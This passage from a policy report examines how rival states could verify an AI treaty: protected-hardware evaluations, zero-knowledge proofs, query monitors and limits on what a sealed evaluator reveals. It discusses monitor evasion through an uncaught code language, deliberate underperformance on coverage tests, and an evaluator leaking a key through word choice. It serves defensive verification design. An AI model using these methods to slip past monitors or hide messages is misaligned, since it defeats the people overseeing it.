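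Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud service with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The protected environment could not use a graphics chip, which made it slow, and it had so little memory that they had to compress the model's weights to 4 bits each. The table compares this prototype with the same model running at higher precision on an unprotected graphics chip.

| | Protected environment | Ordinary graphics chip |
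|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 51.4% | 58.9% |

By these figures, protection made the test about 48 times as expensive. Moving from a graphics chip to an unprotected ordinary processor multiplied the cost by 21.7, the paper's headline figure, and adding protection multiplied it by another 2.2. An evaluation that needed 10 million tokens would cost $580 instead of $12 and take 63 days instead of 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues expect that graphics chips with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to a factor of about five.

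The drop in accuracy matters more for a coverage decision. Under a rule that covered models scoring at least 55%, the protected test would treat a model that scores 58.9% in normal use as not covered. The system can prove that the compressed model came from the original, but not that the two are equally capable. Much of the gap came from answers the software could not read, since the compressed model scored 57.4% when the researchers left those out. Before the test, the states would have to agree on how to count such answers.

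Everyone also has to trust the company that makes the protected hardware. This is awkward for rival states, since at least one of them may have to rely on a foreign chip. The audit could run separately on hardware from several makers, so that each state could choose which attestation to believe, but then a flaw in any one system could leak the model. If there are three makers, each with an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw, the chance that all three results are unreliable is about 0.01%, but the chance that at least one system leaks the model is about 14%.

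A government might also find the flaws more easily than an ordinary criminal would. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its protection to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that current AI chips have had too little real-world testing for anyone to be confident in their security.

### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to show that a model with secret weights produced a given set of answers. The software turns the model's calculations into a list of mathematical constraints. The model's owner runs the test and generates a proof that the answers satisfy all the constraints for weights with a particular hash. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the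 weights.

Proving each inference removes the need to trust a chip maker, but it takes a great deal of computing. For a tiny language model with 250,000 parameters, proving a single inference took about 46 minutes and required a 219-gigabyte file. Checking the proof took under 3 seconds. A language model needs a separate proof for each token it generates, so a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days on one machine, although many machines could share the work. South and colleagues say that these requirements currently rule out using the system on the most advanced models. Faster proof methods could change this.

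One way to save time is to prove only some of the answers. The owner would first commit to all its answers, and the inspector would then demand proofs for a random sample. If the owner had used a different model for 5% of the answers, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those answers about 95% of the time.

The owner also has to decide what to publish. If it releases every answer with its proof, outsiders can look for patterns that don't show in the overall score, such as a face recognition system working much better on white men than on other people. But a rival could use the same answers to train a copy of the model. The owner can add a further proof that keeps the answers secret and reveals only the score, but this takes more computing and prevents any later analysis of the answers. South and colleagues acknowledge that either kind of proof is only as useful as the evaluation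 behind it.

### How soon could these methods work?

Scher and Thiergart roughly rate each method's feasibility and estimate how much research time it needs. They made the estimates in November 2024, assuming that governments strongly support the work.

| Method | Feasibility | Research time | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that the owner reports itself | High | Under 1 year | Gives very little assurance |
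| Protected hardware for evaluations | Medium | 1–4 years | Attacks by states |
| AI systems that work on secret data, including the Evaluations Bot | Medium | 1–4 years | Competence, trustworthiness and jailbreaks |
| A data centre that both states trust | Medium | 1–6 years | Making it secure enough |
| Proof that a test has brought out a model's full ability | Medium | 1–5 years | May be impossible for advanced systems |

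These ranges are wide, and a treaty would probably need several of the methods at once. The last row matters most for a coverage decision, because without it even a perfectly secure test could give a falsely low score.

Baker and colleagues, who drew on 18 expert interviews, are also cautiously optimistic. They think states could eventually verify an agreement through six largely independent layers: security features in AI chips, devices that monitor the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three, which rely on people, could provide some assurance soon, but states will probably be able to evade the hardware layers until these have been researched and tested much more.

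### Why a query monitor can miss most violations

A treaty might also restrict what people do with a model, for example by banning its use to plan cyberattacks. Scher and Thiergart propose a classifier that reads a model's inputs and outputs and returns only "permitted" or "not permitted". One state would design the classifier, and the other would have to run it. A multinational committee, working on computers cut off from outside networks, could examine whatever was flagged.

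Such a monitor checks compliance, and it can tolerate a very low sensitivity. A serious violation would probably take many queries, and finding just one would expose it. If the monitor catches a share s of violating queries and its errors are independent, the chance of catching at least one of n is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

With s at 1% and n at 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor catches or misses each query independently. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the violators find a code language that the monitor never catches, and that otherwise it catches 2% of their queries. Its average sensitivity is still 1%, but the chance of catching at least one of the 300 queries falls to about 50%. A state that intends to cheat will look for this kind of blind spot, so Scher and Thiergart want to hide the monitor's workings from the state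 that runs it.

The monitor has less room for false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would send the committee 1,000 of one million lawful queries, along with about 3 of the 300 violating ones, so only about 0.3% of the flags would be correct. Each false alarm also reveals a lawful and possibly secret query to foreign officials. The monitor therefore needs very high specificity, both to protect confidentiality and to limit the committee's workload.

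A coverage decision has no such second chances, because it gives one verdict on one model. A state that gets a dangerous model past the evaluator can run as many copies as its chips allow. Repeating the test would not expose deliberate underperformance, so the states would need other kinds of evidence. One advantage of Baker and colleagues' six layers is that they provide it. If each layer had an independent 40% chance of exposing a wrongly cleared model, at least one would do so about 95% of the time. Using all six also adds up their false alarms, so each layer would need high specificity.

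A public accusation based on a false alarm could wreck a treaty between rival states. If a false accusation is a quarter as bad as a missed model, the earlier rule for weighing errors would justify an accusation only when the probability that the treaty covers the model is above 20%. The states could start a confidential review on much weaker evidence.

### How much should a sealed evaluator reveal?

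The readable summary for the invented Model K listed ability levels, sample questions and the reasons that might reverse the verdict. Between rival states, almost every line would be sensitive. The levels would show how advanced the owner's model is, and the sample questions would reveal part of the inspector's test. But without them, a reviewer can't tell whether the verdict is sound or the test was broken.

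The evaluator would reveal the least by reporting a single bit, "covered" or "not covered". This is easy to police, but a failed test, such as DeepSeek-R1's in the data for the proposed EU benchmark score, would be reported as "not covered". Adding a third answer, "no valid result", would prevent this while revealing almost nothing more. The treaty would have to limit how often an owner could get that answer, because an owner could otherwise sabotage every test.

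Even a one-bit verdict can reveal a lot if the inspector can repeat the test. An inspector who could choose a new threshold each time would need only seven answers to locate a score between 0 and 100 to within one point. Fixing the threshold helps, but random error still leaks information, because a model just above the threshold will be judged "covered" in some tests and not in others. If its true score is one standard error above the threshold, an inspector could use the share of "covered" verdicts in 100 independent repeats to estimate the score more than six times as precisely as a single measurement would. The treaty therefore has to limit the number of tests as well as the output of each one.

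A fixed form, which the states agree on before the test, can give the reviewer considerably more. It might have five fields, each with four permitted answers:

- the verdict
- whether the test ran properly
- how far the model was from the threshold
- which ability decided the result
- how thoroughly the evaluator tried to bring out the model's abilities

There are 4⁵, or 1,024, ways to fill in this form, so it can carry at most 10 bits. An evaluator rigged to leak a 256-bit encryption key would need at least 26 forms. A page of free text could hide the whole key in choices between words such as "large" and "big", and no reader would notice. Fluent explanations, which a domestic regulator might welcome, are therefore the riskiest kind of output for a treaty evaluator.

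The form still can't settle a dispute about whether the questions were fair or the answers were marked correctly. To settle such a dispute, a panel of experts from both states could read the full file in a closed room and release only a short joint statement. The table compares the three options.

| Output | What a reviewer can check | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | Only that the test produced a verdict | Very little, unless the inspector repeats the test |
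| Fixed form | Whether the test ran properly, and roughly why the model passed or failed | The model's approximate strengths |
| Joint panel in a closed room | The questions, the answers and the marking | Anything that the experts remember |

Experience with nuclear sites suggests that the panel is possible but difficult. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded from their exercises that foreign inspectors can enter sensitive facilities without compromising national security. But in their 2010 exercise, the host was so cautious that the inspectors received no building plans and misunderstood what the facility was for. They could not rule out the host tricking the radiation detector, and they left without a workable inspection plan. A panel whose members see only carefully chosen pages would have the same trouble.

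It would be sensible to use the fixed form for every model and the panel only for disputes. The full record would have to be kept until a dispute arose, in a form neither state could alter. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to an encrypted set of information and later reveals only selected parts. The evaluator could encrypt its record at the end of the test and split the key between the two states, so that neither could open it alone. If they disagreed about one answer, they could open only the pages on that answer.

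The two halves of the panel might still disagree, since each state would choose its own experts. The treaty should therefore specify whether the model counts as covered until they agree. If it counts as uncovered, its owner can gain by stalling. If it counts as covered, the inspecting state can hold up a harmless model by refusing to agree. A fixed deadline, followed by a new test under a different evaluator, would limit how much either could gain.
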